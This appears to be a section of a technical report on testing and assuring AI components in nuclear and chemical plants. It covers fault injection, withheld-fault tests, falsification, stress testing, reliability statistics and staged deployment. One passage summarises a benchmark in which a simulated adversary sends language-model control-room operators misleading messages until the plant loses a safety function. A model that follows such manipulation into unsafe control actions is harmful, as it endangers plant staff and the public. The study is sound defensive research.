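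The main test also covered a narrow range of conditions, since every run started from the same rod positions. When Lee and colleagues trained another version on two sets of starting positions, it came within 5 per cent in 99.6 per cent of runs from the original positions and 90.3 per cent from the new ones, where the largest error was 21.2 per cent. They used the same physics code to produce the training examples and check the results, so errors in the code would not show up as failures. They got good results with a second code after training the model for it, but that code represents a similar kind of reactor.

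The pass mark depended only on the final power. A manoeuvre in which the power overshot the target and came back in time would pass, although the overshoot might trip a real reactor. The model also issued only one command per run, so it could not correct an error as a control system does. Lee and colleagues state that the work does not address sensor faults or abnormal operation, and they present the model as one possible component of a larger system of checks. A HAZOP would have quickly identified some of the missing scenarios: the power reading is "less" than the true power, the rods start to move "late", or only "part of" a bank moves.

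The failures are concentrated enough to suggest a boundary for the AI's task. A few lines of conventional software could reject any command that moves both banks at once and hand the manoeuvre to the existing controller. This would have stopped nearly all of the failures in the main test and required the fallback in fewer than one run in twenty-five. The plant would then have to test the handover as a separate scenario.

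## Searching for scenarios nobody anticipated

A catalogue of scenarios contains only what somebody thought to put in it. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, offers a way to describe what is left out. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a car's camera takes a shadow for an obstacle, and it divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. For the feedwater detector, the division might look like this:

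| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A flow meter fails suddenly at full power and the detector names it | Two neighbouring meters drift together and no alarm appears |
| **Unknown** | An untried combination that the detector would handle correctly | An untried combination in which the detector would blame a healthy meter |

Running the scenarios in the catalogue sorts them into safe and hazardous. Engineers can then reduce the known hazards by improving the model, adding a check or narrowing the operating envelope. Running the catalogue has little effect on the number of unknown hazards, so engineers have to search for those. Finding a hazard makes it known, but the plant is no safer until someone acts on it. Trial operation also uncovers unknown scenarios, but only as fast as they occur in the plant.

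An "unknown" scenario is one that the people doing the work don't know about. A scenario that would surprise staff at one plant may already be described in another plant's event reports, and reading those takes less effort than any search.

### Injecting faults and corrupting sensors

The simplest search takes healthy data and damages it. The engineer picks a sensor, a type of fault, a starting time and a size, all at random within set limits, runs the detector on the altered data, and repeats this thousands of times. *MSQPSO-Optimized MSCC-CAE for Sensor Fault Detection and Localization in Small Modular Reactors*, a study that uses simulated reactor data, gives this formula for a drifting sensor:

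*y*ₘ(*t*) = *y*₉(*t*) + *k*(*t* − *t*₀)

Here *y*₉ is the healthy reading, *y*ₘ is the altered one, *t*₀ is the time the fault begins, and *k* is the speed of the drift. If a feedwater flow meter drifts by 0.1 per cent of its range per hour, its error takes 20 hours to reach 2 per cent, the threshold for a fault at the plant. A stuck sensor keeps repeating the reading it gave at *t*₀, and a sudden jump adds a constant to the healthy reading.

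The engineer can make the errors smaller from run to run to find the point at which the detector stops detecting them. Even a detector with excellent scores elsewhere can miss surprisingly large errors. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) used a public set of simulated data from a pressurised water reactor, with 96 measurements taken every ten seconds in normal operation and in 17 types of accident. Its best detector calculates how far a set of readings is from normal operation, allowing for the way the readings usually move together. The detector was trained only on normal data, yet it detected all 17 types of accident and flagged 96.6 per cent of the individual accident samples.

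The researchers then injected small drifts of half a standard deviation to imitate sensor tampering. The detector flagged 1.5 per cent of those samples, hardly more than the 0.98 per cent of healthy samples it flagged by mistake. The feedwater detector is meant mainly to catch small drifts, similar to those a worn sensor could produce. The false-alarm rate is uncertain too, because it represents at most three false alarms in 302 normal samples, or about 50 minutes of operation. Ohemeng and Sheldon also split those samples at random, which allows the leakage between neighbouring minutes described earlier.

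Random injection takes few resources and needs no special software, but it can only combine types of damage that somebody has programmed. It is therefore more likely to find new combinations and sizes of fault than new kinds.

### Withholding whole kinds of fault

Testers cannot write a test for a fault they have never thought of, but they can check how a model responds to a known fault that was left out of its training. They remove every example of one kind of fault from the training data, including mild variants and any examples used to set the alarm threshold. They then train the model, show it the missing fault, and repeat the process with a different fault removed each time.

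The model can respond to an unfamiliar fault in three ways. It may report that something is wrong but unfamiliar, which is what the testers want. It may report that all is well. Or it may misidentify the fault as a known one, which can be worse than reporting nothing, because staff then follow the wrong procedure with some confidence. Ordinary classifiers are prone to this error because they divide a total probability of 100 per cent among the categories they were built with. A classifier built with only "pump trip", "pipe leak" and "stuck valve" will divide it among those three even if the fault is a fire. Methods that can also reject all the known categories are called open-set recognition. *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models* (Kim, Chae and Koo, 2024) uses this approach to diagnose nuclear plant events.

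*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) shows how much the choice of method and of hidden fault can matter. The study used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that many researchers use to test fault diagnosis. Each model learned normal operation and twelve faults, and the researchers hid one of three others: the loss of a feed stream, random variation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, or a fault whose cause the simulator's documentation lists as unknown. Combining the three hidden faults with six pairs of operating modes gave 18 tests.

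Six established methods for detecting unfamiliar data misclassified, on average, more than half of the hidden-fault samples as known states. The researchers' own method misclassified 1.28 per cent. It treats data from the same fault in two operating modes as two clusters. A method that draws a single boundary around both clusters also encloses the empty space between them, so it can miss an unknown fault that falls there. The new method measures the distance from a sample to the nearest cluster and rejects the sample if that distance is extreme for that cluster.

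The difficulty also depended heavily on which fault the researchers had hidden. The simplest of the six methods, which uses only the classifier's confidence, averaged about 94 per cent accuracy when the lost feed was hidden, 83 per cent for the condenser fault and 72 per cent for the undocumented one. A supplier who hid only the lost feed could therefore report a good result with a poor method. A plant that commissions such a test should ask for every kind of fault to be hidden in turn, and check the worst result as well as the average.

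Li and colleagues also tried the methods on a real test rig with heating and cooling loops, where they hid either a blocked pump or a blocked pipe. Their method scored 99.7 per cent. ViM, one of the six established methods, scored nearly as high, although it had averaged only 74 per cent on the simulated plant. The simplest method fell to 23 per cent. The rig was a much smaller problem, with only three conditions to tell apart. But the ranking of the established methods changed so much between the two that a plant cannot safely choose one from results on another plant's process.

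The new method wrongly rejected 1.12 per cent of samples from known states as unknown. The simulated plant produced a sample every three minutes, or 480 a day. If the same rate applied to normal operation, operators would see about five false reports of an unknown fault each day.

#### An unfamiliar event at a research reactor

*Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) used data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in the United States. One classifier had to detect when the reactor's trip function was unavailable. Another had to determine whether falsified readings or some other malfunction had caused the abnormality. Both used random forests, in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer.

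On test data with the same kinds of event as the training data, the first classifier detected 1,246 of 1,252 abnormal samples and the second made no errors. The researchers then falsified readings on two measurement channels that they had not tampered with in the training data, and added a flood of network traffic. The first classifier now detected 1,179 of 1,540 abnormal samples, or about 77 per cent. Its overall accuracy was still 98.8 per cent, because the test data also included nearly 30,000 healthy samples. The second classifier labelled all 7,522 samples it received as falsified data, although only 1,541 of them were, so in a plant about four in five of its alerts would have sent security staff looking for an attacker who did not exist.

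The readings came from a real reactor, but the researchers made the abnormal data by altering normal recordings, so an actual loss of the trip function might look different. Each sample covered 20 seconds and began one second after the previous one, so the 361 misses come from far fewer separate events, and 77 per cent is a rough figure. The second classifier's collapse is too large for this overlap to explain.

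#### Noticing trouble and naming it

Training a detector only on healthy data effectively withholds every fault from it. In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, Ifeanyi and Coble tested three such detectors on real data from the Hope Creek nuclear plant in the United States, where the fault was fouling of pump screens in the circulating water system. They used data from two periods, 2014 and 2018, which makes the test harder than using two halves of the same month.

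Detecting that something is wrong is easier than recognising that the fault is an unfamiliar one. Ohemeng and Sheldon cite a study by Aseeri that used the same simulated accidents but withheld whole families of them. Its score measures how reliably a model ranks an unfamiliar accident as stranger than a familiar one, where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance. Aseeri's method, SCOPE, scored 0.884, and a distance measure like Ohemeng and Sheldon's scored 0.820. In their own test, which only required separating accidents from normal operation, their distance measure scored 0.999. The tests differ in design, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a plant needs less from a model that only gives warnings than from one that diagnoses faults, and many emergency procedures let operators restore cooling and pressure based on the symptoms before anyone knows the cause.

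A weakness of withheld-fault tests is that the testers choose the faults. A fault that an expert can name, simulate and withhold is probably more like the faults that were not withheld than a new one would be. A bad result is therefore strong evidence against a model, while a good result is weaker evidence for it. The same methods can also flag unfamiliar inputs in service, as part of runtime monitoring.

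### Falsification: looking for the input that breaks a requirement

Random injection wastes most of its runs on situations that the detector handles easily. Falsification uses each result to choose the next run. Engineers write a requirement precisely enough for a computer to calculate how close a run came to breaking it. An optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest value of some quantity, then looks for the input that brings the system closest to breaking the requirement, or breaks it.

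The usual language for such requirements is signal temporal logic. It combines simple comparisons, such as "the score is above 0.70", with words for time: "always" means at every moment in a stated period, and "eventually" means at one moment at least. Suppose that flow meter A drifts while its neighbour B is healthy, and that the detector raises an alarm when a sensor's score passes 0.70. The plant wants an alarm for A within four hours and none for B. With time in minutes from the moment A's error reaches 2 per cent of its range, the requirement is

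eventually[0, 240] (*s*_A > 0.70) and always[0, 240] (*s*_B < 0.70)

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two scores. The robustness value, written ρ, measures the margin by which a run meets the requirement. For "eventually" it takes the best moment, for "always" the worst, and for "and" the smaller of the two margins:

ρ = min(highest *s*_A − 0.70, 0.70 − highest *s*_B)

A positive value means that the run met the requirement, and a negative one that it broke it. An invented search might go like this:

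| Run | Speed of A's drift (% of range per hour) | Change in reactor power | Highest *s*_A | Highest *s*_B | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | None | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.2 | None | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.2 | From 100 to 60 per cent | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.1 | From 100 to 60 per cent | 0.66 | 0.72 | −0.04 |

In run 4 the detector never flags the drifting meter and raises an alarm for the healthy one. Pass-or-fail results alone would not distinguish the three runs that passed. The robustness value falls from run to run, which guides the optimiser towards slower drifts and larger power changes.

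The engineers first set limits, within the operating envelope, on what the optimiser may vary, which here is the speed of the drift and the size and timing of the power change. After a few random runs, the optimiser proposes an input, the simulator runs it, and the program calculates ρ. This cycle repeats until ρ falls below zero or the computing budget runs out. An engineer who knows the plant then checks that the failing input is physically possible. If it is, it goes into the scenario catalogue with some close variants, so that nobody can tune the detector to pass only that case.

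A search that finds no failure is much less informative. If this search had stopped at 0.04, the optimiser could still have missed a worse input in a part of the range it never tried. Falsification is also poor at finding sudden failures. The margin shrinks gradually as a drift slows, but a data link works perfectly until it freezes, so earlier runs show no sign of the problem. Random injection is as good as any other method for finding such failures.

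Searches of this kind may need thousands of runs, and a detailed physics code can be too slow for that. Engineers sometimes replace it with a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the code and runs much faster. But an optimiser searching for extreme results will tend to leave the region where the surrogate is accurate. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) tested a surrogate on 1,100 accident scenarios and found that its errors tended to be larger for scenarios further from its training data. The study used that distance to flag the more distant scenarios for a run on the full code. In a falsification search, the full code should also rerun every failure the surrogate predicts, in case the prediction is wrong.

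### Adaptive stress testing: the likeliest way to fail

An optimiser that searches only for violations of the requirement may return a failure that needs five sensors to break in the same minute. The violation is real, but an engineer would be right to ignore it because it is so unlikely. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, instead searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

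The search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, and the AI component responds as it normally would. At each step the program chooses what happens next, such as a pump trip, a burst of sensor noise or a late response by a technician. Each choice has a probability, ideally taken from plant records. The program receives a reward for reaching a failure and a penalty of −log *p* for each choice of probability *p*, so less likely choices are penalised more. Over many runs it learns, usually by reinforcement learning or a tree search, which sequences reach a failure with the smallest total penalty. These are also the most probable failure sequences, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

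Suppose a flow meter is drifting and the search finds two ways for the detector to miss it. In one, a feedwater pump trips (probability 1 in 1,000 during the period) and a data link freezes (1 in 500), for a combined probability of 1 in 500,000 if the events are independent. In the other, a technician has taken the neighbouring meter out for calibration (1 in 50) while the operators reduce power (1 in 20), which comes to 1 in 1,000. The second sequence is 500 times as likely and involves no equipment failure apart from the drift. The plant can also easily prevent it by forbidding that calibration during planned power changes.

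The ranking is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. If operators usually reduce power to let technicians work on the feedwater system, the two events in the second sequence are not independent, and the true probability could be close to 1 in 50. The search also returns only the most likely path, which may be a small part of the total risk if there are hundreds of slightly less likely ones. It is therefore useful for deciding what to fix next, but poor at estimating how often the detector will fail.

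### Crews as a source of surprise

People do things that no sensor model includes. Dahm and colleagues list a maintenance update that caused a reactor trip at the Hatch plant in the United States in 2008. Staff may also start using the feedwater detector outside its envelope, for instance to decide which of two meters to believe when their readings differ during an accident.

A modest way to include people in a search is to treat their actions as disturbances. The four situations considered for each action in STPA provide a short list of these disturbances, such as a forgotten or late step, which the search program can combine with pump trips and sensor faults. The list doesn't cover mistakes that several people talk one another into.

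*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tried to simulate a control room crew with language models. Three copies of one model played the crew members, each with instructions about the person's knowledge, duties, rank and behaviour under stress. The researchers replayed two real accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew misunderstood the reactor's condition for about 138 minutes, and at Chernobyl in 1986, a senior engineer's authority kept a dangerous test going. In each round, the program reported what had happened at the plant, and the simulated crew members spoke in order of rank. Another copy of the model then read the conversation and scored it on measures such as the time until someone reached the right diagnosis and the share of objections the group suppressed.

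A run passed if it matched the historical record on every measure that applied to that accident. Ten of 23 usable Three Mile Island runs passed, as did 10 of 19 for Chernobyl. In the passing Three Mile Island runs, the right diagnosis took 134.8 minutes on average, close to the historical 138. The failures were all on one measure, the share of wrong procedural decisions, which varied from 0 to 100 per cent between runs. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring for this and think the simulated behaviour was more faithful than the pass rates suggest.

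The close match on the delay is much less impressive because a hidden moderator agent was steering the crew. After every round, it compared the crew's behaviour with history and privately corrected anyone who had strayed, including by solving the problem earlier than the real crew did. All 23 usable runs, including the 13 that failed, had delays between 130 and 140 minutes, as one would expect if the moderator held the crew back until the time the real crew solved the problem. The moderator was on in every run, so one cannot separate its effect from the crew's own behaviour using the published results.

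Two other features of the design limit what a match can prove. Events at the plant followed the historical timeline whatever the crew decided, so a crew that did the right thing could not have changed the outcome. Accounts of both accidents were also very probably in the model's training data, which is another case of leakage. A replay of a known accident can show that a simulator is able to represent that kind of failure, without which it would be of little use, but not how likely a new crew is to fail or whether the simulator would find a kind of failure not yet recorded. A fairer test would switch the moderator off, simulate training exercises that real crews carried out after the model's training ended, and compare the simulated results with the real ones.

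In both accidents, the moderator most often corrected simulated crew members for abandoning the mistaken interpretation that the real crew had kept. Without correction, the simulated operators were more sensible than the real ones, so an engineer who used them in a search alongside the feedwater detector would probably underestimate how long people can hold on to a wrong idea. They may still be worth running as a cheap source of suggestions, such as ways a crew could misread an alarm, which real crews can then try out in a full-scope simulator.

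### Language models as operators under attack

TEAM-SimHRA used language models to stand in for people, while *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested them as the operators. Five copies of a model took the roles of a control room team in a simulated nuclear plant, and a simulated adversary sent the team misleading messages over several turns, adjusting them as it went. A session counted as a successful attack only if the plant lost one of the six critical safety functions defined in the benchmark. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, which is a better measure than asking another language model whether a reply sounds dangerous.

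To compare four models fairly, the researchers recorded 149 attack sessions and replayed the same messages to each model. Between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent of the sessions ended with the loss of a safety function, depending on the model. No session defeated all four models, but 50 of the 149 defeated at least one. Added safeguards, including a safety adviser that was itself a language model, helped some models and made others worse, so a plant cannot judge a safeguard by tests with a different model.

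Lee, Choi and colleagues describe the models' weaknesses as nearly disjoint and suggest that models from different makers could check one another. The failures look independent, which is a slightly weaker claim. If each model failed independently at its own rate, at least one would fail in about 55 of the 149 sessions, close to the observed 50, and almost certainly all four would never fail in the same session. Independence is still useful, because multiplying the failure probabilities of several layers depends on it. But part of the pattern may be due to chance, since each model played each session only once in this comparison and might fail on different sessions if it played them again. Replaying every session several times would show whether the failures come from the models' own weaknesses or from chance in a single run.

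The plant in NRT-Bench is an abstract, text-based simulator, and the researchers say that their results concern the team's behaviour, not reactor physics. The 10 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how often a real attack would succeed, because the adversary wrote some of the messages to target one particular model and did not adapt them to the others. The result does show that a language model's good answers in ordinary scenarios are poor evidence of how it will act when somebody is trying to mislead it.

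### Estimating how much remains unfound

Sooner or later somebody has to decide when to stop searching. A method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking can help. Suppose that engineers run 500 random scenarios and find 12 kinds of failure, five of which occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure is

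*P* = *N*₁ ÷ *n* = 5 ÷ 500 = 1 per cent

where *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of runs. To see why, imagine shuffling the 500 runs and looking at whichever comes last. It would be a surprise only if it held the sole example of its kind, and five of the 500 runs fit that description. The seven kinds that occurred more than once do not enter the calculation, because a run that shows one of them would have surprised nobody.

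The estimate does not show how many kinds remain or how serious they are. One per cent might mean a single undiscovered kind that occurs once in 100 runs, or 50 kinds that each occur once in 5,000. Based on the estimate, another 500 runs should turn up roughly five new kinds at most, and probably fewer, because the more common ones will appear first. The figure is uncertain because it is based on so few kinds that occurred only once. By chance, the engineers could easily have seen two or nine such kinds, which would have given 0.4 or 1.8 per cent.

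The calculation assumes that:

- **The runs are random and independent.** Runs from falsification or adaptive stress testing do not qualify, because the search program deliberately steers them towards failure. Engineers need a separate set of random runs for the estimate.
- **The next run comes from the same source.** If the 500 runs drew on conditions at full power, the estimate does not apply at 40 per cent power.
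- **Nothing changes.** Once engineers retrain the detector to remove the 12 failures, they have a different detector, and the count starts again.
- **The team decides what counts as a "kind" before it counts.** If it splits "missed drift" into a separate kind for each flow meter, there will be more single occurrences and the estimate will rise. Merging kinds lowers it.

The most serious objection is that the estimate covers only further runs from the "same source", the simulator, which cannot produce physics it does not contain. For example, deposits can build up inside a feedwater flow meter and slowly change its reading. If the simulator does not model this fouling, no number of runs will include the fault, and *P* may approach zero while the chance of a surprise in the plant stays the same. This limitation applies to every simulator-based search method in this section, however good its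 optimiser.

The detector receives only sensor readings, so engineers can inject a slow drift without simulating the deposits or other fault that might cause it. Corrupting the readings directly covers many causes that nobody has modelled, as long as the resulting pattern is simple. It works less well when the unknown cause disturbs many sensors at once, because 200 sensors can move together in far more ways than anyone could try, and the injected pattern may be one that no real plant would produce. Engineers can also run the same scenarios on a second physics code written by another team, and rebuild the most worrying ones in a test loop, where real physical effects occur even if nobody has modelled them. Scenarios that these methods miss have to be found at the plant itself, and careful operators will look for them while the detector's output cannot yet affect anything.

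## What test results and trial operation can show

Tests and trials produce counts, such as 29 faults caught and none missed, and plant staff have to decide what failure probability a count supports. The arithmetic is the same for a neural network as for a valve, because it depends only on the outcomes, not on how the component works.

### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose that the feedwater detector misses a fault with probability *p* and that the tests are independent. The chance that it catches all of *n* faults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that misses one fault in ten would still catch ten in a row 35 per cent of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that it is any better than that. To claim with confidence *C* that *p* is below some limit, the plant needs enough tests for a detector exactly at the limit to have only a 1 − *C* chance of passing them all:

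(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of one in ten and 95 per cent confidence, *n* is −2.996 ÷ −0.105 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3 ÷ *p*.

| Claimed limit on the miss probability | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss | Time for four real faults a year to supply the failure-free tests |
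|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | About 7 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 750 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | About 7,500 years |

The 95 per cent figure means that a detector at the limit or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular detector is good enough is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

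If the detector misses one fault in 29 tests, the plant can claim only that the detector misses fewer than about 15 per cent of faults. To claim fewer than one in ten with one miss, it would have needed 46 tests. The plant has to decide before testing whether to run 29 tests with no misses allowed or 46 with one allowed. If the team sees one miss in 29 and then runs 17 more tests, a detector that misses one fault in ten has about a 7 per cent chance of passing, because it has had two opportunities to pass.

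The 29-test plan also often fails good detectors. A detector that misses 5 per cent of faults, half the permitted rate, has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29. A plan with 200 tests and up to 12 misses allowed would pass that detector about four times in five and still meet the 95 per cent standard.

The plant has about forty faults on record. If its engineers kept all of them out of training and the detector caught every one, the result would support the claim, but if it missed even one, forty tests would be too few. If the engineers used half the faults to set the alarm threshold, catching all of the other twenty would support only an upper limit of about 14 per cent on the miss rate.

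### A year of shadow operation

In shadow operation, the AI component runs on live plant data, and the plant records its outputs without acting on them. Suppose that the feedwater detector does this for a year and catches all four faults that occur. Solving the formula for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

A detector that missed 53 per cent of faults would still have a one-in-twenty chance of detecting every fault that occurred during the year. The year's results are therefore far from enough to show that the detector misses no more than one fault in ten, as required.

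Even a score of four out of four may be too high, because it counts only the faults that someone found. If a fifth sensor drifted and neither the detector nor the technicians noticed, the true score is four out of five, and the upper limit rises to about 66 per cent. The technicians should therefore calibrate all the sensors at the end of the trial, including those that seemed healthy. They should also record their own findings before they see the detector's outputs. Otherwise they will look hardest where it raised an alarm, and find more of the faults it caught than of those it missed.

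Shadow operation is much better at measuring false alarms, because healthy sensors supply evidence every minute. The plant allows about twelve false alarms a year, counting an unbroken run on one sensor as one alarm. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, a year with six or fewer supports a rate below twelve a year at 95 per cent confidence. Three months with none would barely support the same conclusion, and would miss the other seasons. The trial also exposes practical problems that prepared test data tend to hide, such as readings that arrive late or in the wrong units.

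Engineers can get more faults by injecting artificial ones into a copy of the live data. This allows hundreds of tests against real plant noise, but the engineers choose which faults occur and how often, and the formula depends on that choice.

### Tests have to resemble real demands

The number of failure-free tests supports a claim about service only if engineers draw the tests in the same proportions as the demands the component will meet there. These proportions are the operational profile. Suppose that the detector misses 1 per cent of sudden sensor failures and 40 per cent of slow drifts. In the earlier example, 36 of the 40 recorded faults were sudden failures. In tests with that mixture, it would miss

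0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 4.9 per cent

of faults. But the records contain only faults that somebody noticed, and a sudden failure is easier to notice than a drift. If half of the real faults are drifts, the same detector misses 20.5 per cent of them and fails the requirement.

For the same reason, the plant cannot put the nine pairwise scenarios or the output of a falsification search into the formula, because engineers chose them for variety or difficulty. Randomly chosen test data can also mislead. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), research commissioned by ONR, points out that splitting one data set into training and test parts cannot reveal a systematic gap in the data, because both parts have the same gap.

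A test that copies the operational profile contains few of the rare situations that matter most. Importance sampling partly solves this problem. Engineers run more of the difficult cases, then weight each result by how common the case is in service divided by how common it is in the test.

Suppose that 2 per cent of faults occur while reactor power is changing, and that a falsification search found most of its failures there. A thousand ordinary tests would include only about 20 such faults. The engineers instead run 500 tests with the power changing, each with a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, and 500 at steady power, each with a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96. If the detector misses 50 faults in the first group and one in the second, the estimated miss probability in service is

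(50 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.004

or about one in 250. The unweighted rate would be 5.1 per cent. The single miss at steady power contributes almost as much to the result as the other 50 together, so the estimate is still uncertain. It also depends on the 2 per cent. If 10 per cent of faults actually occur during power changes, the detector would miss about one in 85.

Importance sampling cannot make up for a simulator that leaves something out. If a fraction *u* of real demands have a feature the simulator lacks, and the detector might miss all of them, the miss probability in service could be as high as

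*p*(real) = (1 − *u*) × *p*(simulated) + *u*

A fast simulator might run 29,956 tests overnight and support a claimed failure probability of one in ten thousand for the simulated plant. But if one real fault in a thousand involves physics that the simulator lacks, such as deposits in a flow meter, the claim for the real plant can be no better than about one in a thousand. The fraction of real faults that involve such missing physics, *u*, is a guess.

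### Using what the plant already believes

Assessors usually have some opinion of a component before they test it. The detector may have done well in simulation, or a similar one may have worked elsewhere. Bayesian inference combines this earlier belief with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible value of *p*, and nobody can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

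Say that the assessors are 80 per cent confident that the detector misses no more than 2 per cent of faults. In the worst case consistent with this, the 80 per cent all belongs to detectors that miss exactly 2 per cent, and the other 20 per cent to detectors that only just exceed the permitted 10 per cent, because those are the hardest to expose by testing. After *n* tests without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets its requirement is at least

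0.8 × 0.98ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.90ⁿ)

The assessors' confidence is 80 per cent before any tests. The four faults caught in the shadow year raise it to 85 per cent, and 19 caught faults would raise it to 95 per cent. That is ten fewer than the failure-free formula requires, but if the assessors had started at 50 per cent confidence, they would need 35.

The method shows how much of the final figure comes from confidence held before the trial. For conventional software, much of that initial confidence comes from a well-controlled development process. Adelard argues that following good practice offers less assurance for a trained model, because nobody can trace its requirements through to its behaviour. An assessor who accepts that argument should start with less confidence in an AI component and ask for more tests.

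### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Two papers published in 1993 set out a limit on what testing can show, and it still applies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail less often than once in hundreds of millions or billions of hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that software fails no more than once in a billion hours on average, testers would have to run it for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten this to 340 years.

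Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One was to predict the final failure rate from how the rate falls during debugging, but they found that this still needed far too much testing. The other was to run several separately written versions and multiply their failure probabilities. This is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that by experiment at such low failure rates takes about as much testing as before.

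Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took a Bayesian approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If assessors start with no preference between possible failure rates, and a system then runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After four years without failure, the chance of another four is one half, and the chance of another 36 is one in ten. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims extreme reliability after a modest trial must have been nearly sure of it beforehand for other reasons.

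This limit does not affect the feedwater detector, because the detector only has to catch nine faults in ten and the plant keeps its other protection. It would affect an AI component that replaced the reactor protection system. Between those extremes, testing is more practical with simulated demands than real ones, because operators can simulate thousands but may wait centuries for real ones to occur.

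### Introducing an AI component in stages

No practical trial can test everything operators need to know about an AI component, so they usually increase its influence in steps. Each step provides evidence that the previous one could not.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Engineers run the AI on recorded plant data | How it responds to past faults | New conditions, and the plant's response to the AI |
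| Shadow operation | The AI runs on live data and nobody acts on it | False alarms, data problems and current faults | How people use its outputs |
| Advice | Staff see the output and decide what to do | Whether staff understand and use it well | What would have followed from advice they rejected |
| Limited control | The AI changes a few settings, and staff can take over | How the AI and the plant affect each other | Rare events and behaviour outside the permitted limits |

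Shadow operation is a nearly complete test of a detector's software, since the detector's outputs would not have changed the readings anyway. It is a much weaker test of a controller. If the AI would have opened a valve and the operator left it closed, the next reading reflects the operator's choice and doesn't show whether opening the valve would have worked. A controller can match the operators' actions for months in shadow operation and still become unstable when its own actions start to determine its next inputs.

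The stages resemble Adelard's four levels of AI autonomy: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for the first three before attempting the fourth. ONR favours extra protection in early operation and says that operators may later relax controls that experience shows to be unnecessary. The design therefore has to allow the arrangements to change. Operators should also write down in advance which results permit the next stage and which send the component back, because people otherwise tend to treat an uneventful month as success.

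### Reinforcement learning at a chemical plant

A chemical plant at Yokkaichi in Japan has taken an AI controller from simulation to routine use. The published evidence comes from the supplier, Yokogawa, and the company that runs the plant, which both have an interest in a good result. The plant belonged to JSR when the trial began and to ENEOS Materials from April 2022. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

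The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. It learned on a simulator, not on the column. According to Yokogawa (2022), after this training engineers ran the model on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. Control Global adds that operators reviewed the AI's recommendations for six months and manually entered those they accepted.

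Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and lasted 35 days. The companies reported no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after a field test of almost a year, in which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. An ENEOS manager said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

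If these claims are accurate, they set an upper limit on the failure rate. For a component that works continuously, that limit is about three divided by the length of the failure-free period, at 95 per cent confidence. The first 35 days therefore support a claim of less than one failure in about 12 days. Four years support a claim of less than one failure in about 16 months, if conditions stayed broadly the same and somebody would have recorded any failure. This is useful evidence for a controller backed by other protection, but far too little for the last barrier against an explosion.

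Successive valve adjustments took place in nearly the same conditions, so they are not independent tests. Counting them as independent gives a more flattering figure. At one every 15 minutes, there were 3,360 adjustments in the 35 days, which would put the chance of a bad one below one in a thousand. The number of serious disturbances would be a better count, but the companies did not publish it.

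The companies also reported that the AI used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, with a similar reduction in carbon dioxide. The comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level. Yokogawa gives less evidence for its claim of improved safety. It reasons that operators with less manual work make fewer errors, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for errors or incidents.

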